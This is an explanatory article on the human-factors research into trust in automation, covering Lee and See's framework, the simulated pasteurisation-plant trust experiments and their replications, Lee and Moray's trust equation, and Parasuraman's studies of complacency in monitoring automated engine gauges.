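# Trust in automation, from control rooms, cockpits and cars to AI

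## What trusting an automatic system means

Trust in automation is a research topic in human factors, the study of how well people and equipment work together. Researchers study why people depend on autopilots, controllers, alarms and computer advice, when they depend on them too much, and when they reject automation that would have helped. Much of the early work dealt with factories, power stations and cockpits. Later studies covered cars, medical images and, most recently, AI chatbots and software agents.

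Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), use "automation" broadly, for any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. They begin their review with cases where the partnership between person and machine failed. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted its autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected the new automatic controllers, which defeated much of the purpose of installing them.

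### From operator to supervisor

Automatic control moved the operator away from direct contact with the work. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the first to write about trust in machines, described this change in stages in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020). At first the operator handles the physical task directly, and later works through displays and controls. Computers are then added between the operator and the task to improve the displays and carry out commands. Once the computer has its own sensors and actuators, it can run the task alone for short periods. By the last stage, one person oversees several such processes, perhaps from far away.

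This job is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop in Florida, explains the term by analogy with a manager and staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while a computer measures the process and corrects it without waiting for instructions.

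Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. The supervisor alternates quickly between monitoring and small adjustments, but uses lessons to improve plans over much longer periods. The person's share of this work varies from plant to plant. In the nuclear power stations of the time, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards in an extreme fault, but operators had to take the follow-up actions, and they managed less threatening failures entirely themselves.

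A supervisor of this kind cannot know everything that happens in the system, and might not be able to take it all in even if the information were available. At some point the person has to let the machine run without checking it fully. People face the same difficulty with one another, and psychologists had studied how they deal with it, under the heading of trust, since at least the 1950s. Sheridan proposed that trust might also govern how people deal with automation. Lee and See later explained why: trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, and it lets people choose when they cannot fully understand what they are choosing.

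Sheridan and Hennessy added that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how good it is. An operator who doubts a sound system may spend a lot of extra time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point will prefer to do the task by hand. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite work from 1982 in which relative novices sometimes chose a computer algorithm for a task even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves.

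Psychology's account of trust between people applies only partly to machines, because a machine has no intentions and does not care what its operator thinks of it. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested whether this difference matters in a 2000 experiment that Lee and See describe. Participants could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Their willingness to delegate to the supposed person depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others. Their willingness to delegate to the controller did not, and it was more closely tied to how much they trusted their partner. One explanation is that people think they share responsibility with a human partner but bear all of it when the partner is a machine.

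### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Before 2004, researchers used the word "trust" for several things. Some meant an expectation that another person will keep their word, others a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, and others the state of being at risk. That year, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. The question of trusting a machine arises only when something the person wants depends on the machine.

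They placed this attitude in a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a thing give rise to an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and the behaviour is reliance, which means letting the automation do the task or following its output.

An operator can trust an automatic system without relying on it. Suppose she has watched a controller hold a tank at the right temperature for months. She believes it is accurate, trusts it, and intends to switch it on the next time the inflow becomes unsteady. When that happens, the controller needs a minute to set up but the tank will overheat in twenty seconds, so she turns the valve by hand. She trusts the controller as much as before, so it would be a mistake to infer from her behaviour that she doesn't.

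Lack of time affects whether intention becomes behaviour. Lee and See list other influences on the intention itself: workload, the effort of switching the system on, perceived risk, and self-confidence, meaning a person's belief in their ability to do the task without the automation. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to favour manual control. In one study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, who were less confident that they knew the roads.

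People's answers to a trust questionnaire may be a poor guide to what they will do, because so many other things influence their behavior. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 military aviators who performed four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this particular system predicted how much they used it. They handed over tracking and resource management more readily than the other tasks, and they accepted more of the system's prompts when their mental workload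 was high.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, though the result fits the larger review. Both findings also concern differences between people, so one person's trust and reliance can still rise and fall together over time, as they did in the pasteurisation-plant experiments of the 1990s.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

A 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard names for the ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, as with the Royal Majesty's crew, and it can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as in the paper mills. They write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

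Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, so that the operator's job consists of whatever tasks are left over. Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued in 1983 that these leftover tasks demand the very skills that automation allows to fade. Abuse also encourages the other two errors. For example, if a manager installs a warning system that sounds all day, the staff learn to ignore it.

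The three terms date from a time when most users of automation were trained professionals. Janssen, Donker and colleagues, in *History and future of human-automation interaction* (2019), reviewed fifty years of articles in one journal and found that a growing share concerned people without training, such as the drivers of partly automated cars. They expect misuse and disuse to matter more in this group, because untrained users may start with wrong ideas of what a system can do.

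To judge whether someone's reliance on automation is inappropriate, one has to compare it with what the automation can do. A bad outcome alone does not prove misuse, because even a very good controller sometimes fails, and relying on it can still be right.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See compare a person's trust with the automation's capability in three ways. Calibration is how well the two match. Overtrust, which exceeds the capability, can lead to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of it, can lead to disuse. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects different levels of capability. It is poor when capability varies widely but trust barely changes. Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next (temporal specificity).

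A person's trust can be right on average and still lack resolution. Suppose the tank controller produces a good batch 95 percent of the time when the inflow is steady and 55 percent of the time when it is not. Each condition holds for half of the batches, so the controller's overall success rate is 75 percent. An operator who expects 75 percent success in every batch is right on average, but he undertrusts the controller by 20 points when the inflow is steady and overtrusts it by 20 points when it is not. He leaves the controller on all the time because he manages only 70 percent by hand in either condition.

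| What the operator does | Good batches out of 100, steady inflow | Good batches out of 100, unsteady inflow | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller always on | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| Always by hand | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Controller when steady, by hand when unsteady | 95 | 70 | 165 |

He loses 15 good batches because he doesn't tell the conditions apart, all of them to misuse when the inflow is unsteady. A more skilled colleague, who manages 80 percent by hand, might also expect 75 percent from the controller in all conditions. She would never switch it on and would produce 160 good batches, when using it only in steady conditions would have given her 175. She would also lose 15, but to disuse. The same level of trust can therefore lead to misuse or disuse, depending on how good the person is at the task.

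Better temporal specificity would help both of them, because their trust would then drop whenever the inflow became unsteady. Functional specificity matters when a system has several parts. It lets an operator keep trusting the temperature controller after the pump controller has failed.

### Performance, process and purpose

People need information about a machine to trust it appropriately, and Lee and See sort this information into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability, predictability and record so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

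Suppose the plant is now about to heat a thick syrup in a tank whose controller has only ever handled thin liquids. The controller's excellent record with thin liquids is little guide to how it will handle syrup. An operator who knows that it was designed for thin liquids has a reason to be careful. One who also knows that it measures the temperature at a single point can work out what may go wrong, since syrup mixes slowly and may be much hotter elsewhere in the tank.

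The three kinds correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, which organisational researchers had identified as the grounds of trust between people. Benevolence fits machines least, because they cannot wish their operators well. Trust in a machine's purpose is therefore really trust in its designers' intentions. But Lee and See note that people may credit automation with motives of its own as it takes on human features such as speech.

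In close relationships between people, trust tends to start from predictable behaviour and end in something like faith. With machines the order can be reversed. Operators who had read what a system was for trusted its purpose before they had seen it do anything. Lee and See conclude that trust has no fixed sequence of stages and grows from whatever information is available at the time. Trust with only one basis tends to be fragile, and understanding motives strengthens it more than a good record alone does.

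*Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019) gives a more detailed list of seven attributes, taken from an early paper of Sheridan's on military command and control. Five describe the machine: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, and whether it signals what it will do next. The other two, familiarity and dependence, describe the user's relation to it. Which attribute matters most depends on the setting. For the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor in an emergency, Sheridan considers reliability critical and nearly everything else irrelevant. With a coffee machine, understandability can matter more than reliability, since a buyer may return a reliable one because the instructions make no sense.

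### The loop between trust and use

People learn most of what they know about a machine's performance by using it, so trust and reliance influence each other. An operator who distrusts an automatic controller is unlikely to switch it on. While it is off, she can't see how well it works, so her trust is unlikely to grow even if the controller is good. Lee and See argue that small differences in initial trust can therefore become large ones. For example, two operators may start with nearly the same impression of the controller. One tries it, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other stays with manual control and may trust the controller less over time.

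The loop can also raise trust too high. Operators may check a highly trusted controller less often, so their trust keeps growing even if occasional faults occur. Trust takes time to adjust in both directions. After a fault, it falls and then recovers gradually, a pattern that Lee and Neville Moray described with an equation.

How easily people can judge a system without relying on it depends on the type of automation. When a system marks possible targets on a screen, a sceptical user can ignore the marks and still see whether they were right. But operators can observe how an automatic pump controller behaves only while they rely on it. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust does not fully recover when a faulty controller improves, because people who have gone back to manual control don't see the improvement. Early experience has a strong effect on trust for a similar reason. In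 experiments by Fox and Boehm-Davis, trust held up better when a system started out reliable and got worse than when it started out unreliable and got better.

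## The simulated pasteurisation plant: measuring trust in a controller

Sheridan's idea that trust governs how people deal with automation is hard to test in a real plant, where faults are rare and researchers can't schedule them. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray used a computer simulation of a dairy plant, in which they could make a pump malfunction and then ask operators how much they trusted it. John Lee, who later wrote the 2004 review with See, ran similar experiments with Moray soon afterwards. Muir's experiments were not published in a journal until 1996, four years after Lee's first results.

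### The plant and the questions

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant for a replication and described how it works. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the first vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run empty, which shuts the plant down.

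The operator always adjusts the heater's steam by hand. She can run the pump manually, by typing in a target flow rate, or automatically, with a controller that matches the flow to the incoming milk. John Lee's version of the plant pasteurised orange juice and had two pumps and a heater, each with its own automatic controller, so an operator could automate some parts of the work and do the others by hand.

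Muir and Moray introduced errors into the pump's control and its display. In the replication, a pump with a constant control error moved 10 percent more milk than the operator had requested. One with a variable control error missed the target by a random amount, typically about 2 percent. The display could be accurate, consistently 10 percent too high, or randomly wrong. The three kinds of control and three kinds of display made nine plants. Each operator ran all nine, knowing only that equipment problems might occur.

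After every run the operators filled in a questionnaire by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". The main ratings were these:

| Rating | What the operator judged |
|---|---|
| Competence | Does the pump work properly and deliver the requested flow? |
| Responsibility | Does it do the task its designers intended and maintain the volume in the system? |
| Predictability | Can the operator foresee its behaviour from moment to moment? |
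| Dependability | Can she count on it to do its job? |
| Faith | Will it cope with other situations in the future? |
| Overall trust | How far does she trust the pump? |

### What raised and lowered trust

Muir took competence and responsibility from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who had described trust between people as a set of expectations. We expect a surgeon to be skilled and to put the patient's interests before her own. Muir thought skill would matter more with machines. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that it did. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

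Trust tended to grow with experience when the pump was accurate or consistently wrong, but not when its errors varied at random. One likely reason is that an operator can correct for a consistent error. If a pump always moves 10 percent too much, she can ask for 91 litres to get about 100. She can't correct for random errors this way, because she doesn't know whether the pump will move too much or too little next.

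When one function of the pump went wrong, operators also trusted its other function less, but they didn't extend their distrust to an independent component of the same plant. Their trust therefore had some of what Lee and See later called functional specificity, as they distinguished between components better than between the functions of one component.

### Does trust in a machine start with faith?

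Muir expected trust in a machine to develop from predictability to dependability to faith, the order that the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues had described in 1985 for close relationships.

To test this, Muir and Moray used regression to find which rating best accounted for differences in overall trust, separately for early training, late training and the experiment proper. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of the expected order. The result makes some sense, since a beginner has seen too little of the machine to judge whether it is predictable. It became one of the most cited findings in the field.

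Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan and analysed data from the nine who kept the plant running. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for on its own.

| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
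| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Experimental plant without errors | 69% | 90% | 52% |

*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported two more experiments, one of them with engineering students, as in the original study. In both, dependability was again the best initial predictor, and predictability and faith came later. These results support neither Muir's prediction nor the order she and Moray found. Jieun Lee's thesis also includes a replication with engineering students, in which faith was the best predictor at the end of training. However, the thesis shares some of its analysis with the 2022 article, so the two are not fully independent.

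The replications don't establish a new order with much certainty either. The analyses in Japan each covered only nine or ten people, and the original sample was smaller than twelve. Operators who rated the pump highly on one question usually rated it highly on the others, so a regression has difficulty separating them. The dependability question, whether one can count on the pump to do its job, is also very close to asking whether one trusts it.

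Some other findings held up better. A randomly wrong display lowered overall trust from 83 to 75 points out of 100 in the first replication, and also lowered trust among the engineering students. These students also trusted the pump's *control* less when its *display* was randomly wrong (69 points against 81), which fits the finding that distrust spreads within a component.

Errors in the pump's actual flow had no clear effect on overall trust in either group, so the phrase "any sign of incompetence" is probably too strong. Some participants had not noticed the errors. Jieun Lee points out that the new plant ran at about 20 litres per second, whereas a picture of the original plant shows 80, so a 10 percent error would be only 2 litres per second instead of 8.

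Responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine plants of the first replication, whereas Muir and Moray found competence to be the better predictor. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the "responsibility" question asks whether the pump does the task its designers intended and has little to do with moral duty. In both studies, operators trusted the pump more when they thought it did its job well.

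### An equation for trust over time

John Lee and Moray wanted to know how trust changes from one trial to the next. Their participants completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each. Trust rose a little while the pumps worked and fell sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40, according to the summary in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021).

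Lee and Moray first tried an ordinary regression, in which trust depended on the plant's current performance and on whether a fault was present. A model of this kind has no memory. It predicts that trust will return to normal as soon as the fault is gone. In the experiment, however, the effects of faults were spread over several trials, as John Lee (1992) reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, his dissertation. He and Moray therefore added values from the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the full equation:

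T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

The trust and performance terms have the same form in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024). The symbols mean the following:

- T(t) is the operator's trust after trial t, and T(t−1) is her trust after the trial before.
- P(t) is the plant's performance, measured as total output divided by total input.
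- F(t) represents the fault, and is zero when there is none.
- A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. A₂ is negative if faults lower trust.
- φ₁ sets how much of the previous trust carries over. φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault still count.
- a(t) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

An example shows how the equation produces a slow recovery. It has no random variation and uses coefficients invented for illustration, not taken from Lee and Moray's data: φ₁ = 0.7, A₁ = 2, φ₂ = 0.5, A₂ = −2 and φ₃ = 0.25. The plant normally turns 80 percent of its input into good juice, and trust has settled at 8. In trial 2, a pump fails (F = 1) and performance drops to 60 percent. From trial 3 on, the plant works normally again.

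| Trial | Carried over from previous trust | Effect of performance | Effect of fault | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 2.40 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 2 (fault) | 5.60 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 2.20 | −0.50 | 5.62 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 2.40 | 0 | 6.33 |
| 5 | 4.43 | 2.40 | 0 | 6.83 |
| 6 | 4.78 | 2.40 | 0 | 7.18 |
| 7 | 5.03 | 2.40 | 0 | 7.43 |
| 8 | 5.20 | 2.40 | 0 | 7.60 |

Trust barely moves in trial 3, although the pump is working again, because the operator still gives some weight to the fault and poor output of trial 2. After that, trust closes 30 percent of the remaining gap in each trial. Six trials after the fault, it is still 0.4 points below where it began. If φ₁ were 0.9, trust would close only 10 percent of the gap in each trial.

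The equation can predict impossible ratings when a fault continues. If the pump in the example stayed broken, predicted trust would fall to 5.6, 3.2, 1.6 and then 0.4, which is below the lowest rating on the scale. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) notes that linear models in general have this problem, so researchers have to cut off predictions that run past the end of the scale. Guo and Yang's model, in which trust stabilises as a person gains experience with the same machine, predicted the trust of their 39 participants better than a version of Lee and Moray's model did.

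Real operators also differed from the example in how they responded to a continuing fault. According to Jieun Lee's account of the 1992 experiment, trust was lowest when the fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued. The equation can reproduce this if φ₃ is sufficiently negative, so that a fault already present in the previous trial reduces trust less than a new one. Perhaps the operators had learned to work around the broken pump.

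Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues make the more basic objection that Lee and Moray did not explain why trust should be a simple sum of past trust, performance and faults. It is also unclear how to apply the equation to other settings, because someone first has to decide what counts as performance and what counts as a fault.

### Failures usually weigh more than successes

Lee and Moray's participants experienced very few faults, so the large drops in trust might have come from surprise. Yang and colleagues tested whether failures still affect trust more than successes do when failures are common. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then, in 40 trials, asked them which of two pictures they had seen before. After answering, participants received advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. They then gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct,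 and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

On average, it took nearly three pieces of good advice to make up for one piece of bad advice. Surprise can't fully explain this, because the least reliable aid was wrong in 12 of the 40 trials.

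The participants' trust in the aid depended on their own answers as well as on its accuracy. Those who had answered correctly at first lost more trust when bad advice led them to a wrong final answer than when they ignored it, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Good advice also raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. Lee and Moray's equation has no term for how well the operator would have done alone.

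Not everyone gives failures more weight than successes, however. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to supervise a simulated group of robots searching for survivors and to report whenever their trust rose or fell. The researchers fitted separate equations for times when the robots did better or worse than their earlier average, then grouped people by how much of their trust carried over from one moment to the next in each case. About 59 percent gained and lost trust at roughly the same rate, 33 percent lost it quickly and gained it slowly, and 8 percent did the opposite.

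Even in the symmetrical group, the weight of performance in the equation was 24.2 when the robots did worse than before and only 8.9 when they did better. A typical person therefore seems to react more strongly to bad performance, but a designer would be wrong to assume that every user does.

Trust tends to fall most after the first failure and less after later ones, according to earlier research cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robots that make mistakes. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, two isolated faults of the same size cause the same drop, however many faults the operator has already seen.

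Trust can also recover before the machine's performance improves. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction tasks. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot delivered material successfully, then fell to 57.0 after it failed. When the robot showed a sad face and played an apology, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 percent of the loss without any new evidence that the robot could do the task. The robot had also shown a happy face after its success, so the earlier rise may not be due to performance alone.

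### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who doesn't switch on the controller has to do the work herself. Lee and Moray therefore asked operators to rate their self-confidence in manual control as well as their trust in the controller. In their second model, published in 1994, operators tend to use automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence is higher.

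Suppose an operator rates her trust in a pump controller at 7 and her own ability to run the pump at 5. She leaves the controller on until a fault lowers her trust to 4, then takes over. A colleague who also trusts the controller at 7 but rates his own ability at 8 would have run the pump by hand all along. Their trust ratings alone could not explain why they behaved differently before the fault.

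Some people lean towards manual control and others towards automation, even when the gap between their trust and self-confidence is the same. John Lee included these individual biases in a time-series model of the same family as the trust equation, and the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. When he repeated the experiment with different faults, the model again described what operators did. The biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

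This is a good fit, but the biases, rather than trust and self-confidence, account for part of the variance. The biases may also help explain why Patton and Wickens found such low correlations between trust and reliance across people. Two operators who trust a controller equally may use it very differently if one prefers to work by hand.

The replications of Muir and Moray's experiment show how large such differences can be. In Jieun Lee's first group of students, three ran the pump only by hand and three used only the automatic mode. On average, this group used automatic mode 64 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in the original experiment and 27 percent among the engineering students.

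Muir and Moray had found a high correlation between trust and use of the automation. The correlation was weaker in the first replication (0.31) and close to zero among the engineering students (0.09). Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation since the 1980s, or that the first group found manual control so difficult that they lost confidence in themselves. The second explanation would fit Lee and Moray's model, but she did not measure self-confidence in that group.

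In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992), Lee and Moray report that when a disturbance made the plant hard to run by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control, even when manual control led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when faults disabled the automatic control. The comparison of trust with self-confidence can explain this only if the disturbance did little to lower the operators' self-confidence, perhaps because they blamed the plant.

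Gao and Lee developed a later model, in 2006, that allows for delay. They treated the operator's preference for automation as something that builds up step by step, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give their equation as:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + s·d + ε(n)

Here P(n) is the preference for automatic over manual control at step n (not the plant's performance), d is how much better automatic control currently seems, and ε(n) is random variation. The value of s determines how quickly the preference follows d. Take an operator whose preference stands at +2 when a fault changes d to −1. If s is 0.5, her preference turns negative after two steps and she takes over. If s is 0.1, this takes eleven steps, and she keeps relying on a controller that already seems worse to her than working by hand. (These numbers are again only illustrative.)

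All these models treat trust and self-confidence as separate quantities, but Yang and colleagues doubt that they are. In their experiment, people who had got the answer wrong by themselves gained more trust from good advice, so ability affected how trust changed. An operator who is bad at running the pump may therefore become more willing to use the controller both because she has less confidence in herself and because she is more impressed when the controller gets it right.

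Trust also affects how closely operators watch a machine once they have handed work over to it. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. In John Lee's fourth experiment, which examined the information operators used to control the plant, operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Checking a good controller less often frees time for other work, but makes the operator less likely to be looking at it when it fails.

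## The engine-monitoring experiments: why people miss failures of reliable automation

Muir and Moray's operators watched automation less the more they trusted it, and the same habit worried aviation researchers. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of incidents from American pilots, already listed this problem in its coding manual as "complacency", a self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In experiments the word usually means, more narrowly, checking automation less than one should and so missing its failures or noticing them late.

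Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, looked for complacency in the laboratory and did not find it. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path, which meant comparing the altitudes one by one. Half the students had an aid that announced such pairs. The researchers told them that the aid would miss a few and that backing it up was an important part of their task. It missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

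The aided students caught 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students). Students without the aid caught 36 of the same 40. At the first failure, the aided students took 28 seconds to notice the pair and the others took 14. By the end, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, mostly because the unaided students had slowed down. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the gap to widen as students came to depend on the aid.

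The researchers were cautious in their conclusions. Two hours is a short time, and students who knew they were the backup may have tried harder than a controller would after months with a system that almost never fails. The students also had only one screen to watch.

### Three tasks at once

Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America gave people more to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the method and an experiment with 24 people, evidently the first of the two.

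Each person worked on a simple flight simulation with three windows on one monitor. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. In the second, they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, while pumps occasionally stopped working. The third showed four engine gauges for temperature and pressure, whose pointers wobbled around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle, indicating an engine malfunction.

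An automatic monitor checked the gauges. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press a key. After that the gauge returned to normal by itself, so someone who overlooked a failure might never learn of it.

For half of the participants, the monitor's reliability stayed constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block (87.5 percent) or 9 of them (56.25 percent). For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told all participants to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks because gauge monitoring was automated, but also told them that the monitor was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions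 it missed.

People with a constant monitor detected 33 percent of its failures, and people with a variable one detected 82 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in all eleven blocks that followed. When the researchers switched the monitor off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group caught more malfunctions than before, though still fewer than the variable group.

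In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected nearly every failure, whether reliability varied or not. Detection suffered when people had other work to do, which also helps explain Thackray and Touchstone's result. Their students had 90 seconds to find each pair of aircraft, which might have made the task easier, but the people who watched only the gauges did very well with a shorter limit.

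Among people whose monitor had constant reliability, those with the less reliable one did not detect a significantly larger share of its failures. It failed seven times every ten minutes, which gave them plenty of evidence that it needed watching. There were probably only six people at each level of reliability, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that people stopped checking more because the monitor's reliability was constant than because it was high. The researchers had predicted something like this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that people form when they first meet something and keep when they meet it again in the same form.

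The person and the monitor together also caught more malfunctions when reliability varied. The table applies the two group averages, 33 and 82 percent, to each type of monitor.

| Monitor | Malfunctions caught by the monitor, out of 16 | Caught by the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 14 | 0.7 | 14.7 |
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 9 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| Alternating between the two (average) | 11.5 | 3.7 | 15.2 |

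On these figures, the alternating monitor with an attentive person catches slightly more failures than the better monitor with an inattentive one. The better monitor catches 2.5 more failures itself, but the person using it catches 3 fewer, which cancels the whole benefit. The difference is too small to justify making a monitor worse on purpose.

### Rare failures and experienced operators

Parasuraman's group addressed two weaknesses of these experiments. Most of the participants were not pilots, and an automatic monitor that misses one malfunction in eight would never be used in a real cockpit. Lee and See report that the group repeated the experiment with highly experienced pilots in 1994 and got the same result. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested monitoring for a single failure, which is much closer to what a pilot faces, and again found that people with several tasks monitored poorly.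 Reliability high enough for a real aircraft therefore doesn't remove the problem, and it gives people even less reason to look.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance and lowered their workload when it worked. But when it failed to announce a conflict, they were less likely to spot it than when they worked without any aid. Thackray and Touchstone's students had shown no such loss, perhaps because they had less to attend to than a working controller.

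Practice does not seem to help much. In the 1992 account, the gap between the constant and variable groups grew over two hours, so people did not learn to monitor better simply by spending time with the automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice cannot overcome it. Their explanation centres on attention, which manual tasks draw away from the automated task.

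If that is right, people who miss failures should look at the automated display less. Eye-tracking of air traffic controllers linked missed conflicts to fewer looks at the radar. But looking may not be enough. Duley and colleagues (1997) placed the automated gauges on top of the tracking display, so people had them in view while following the target. They still missed the monitor's failures, seemingly because their attention was on the tracking. Moving an important gauge to the middle of a pilot's view may therefore help less than a designer hopes.

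A display can also make a failure easier or harder to notice. Parasuraman and Riley list salience, workload, and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. In the 1993 experiment, the monitor's failures were very inconspicuous because the green light stayed on.

### When it pays not to look

Neville Moray, of the pasteurisation experiments, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Every look at the gauges takes time from something else. If failures are rare enough, a sensible operator will seldom look and will therefore miss some. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that to call this complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". To prove complacency, researchers would have to work out how often a person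 ought to look, and then show that people looked less often.

Suppose, for example, that a look at the gauges lowers tracking performance by one point and that a fault the monitor misses stays visible for ten seconds (both values are invented). The 87.5 percent monitor misses two faults every ten minutes, so a missed fault is visible for 20 of those 600 seconds, and a look at a random moment has a 3.3 percent chance of finding one. Whether the look is worth losing a point depends on how much catching a fault is worth.

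| Monitor | Chance that a look finds a missed fault | Expected gain if a catch is worth 20 points | Expected gain if a catch is worth 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% reliable | 3.3% | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 56.25% reliable | 11.7% | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| One missed fault in 100 hours | 0.003% | 0.0006 | 0.003 |

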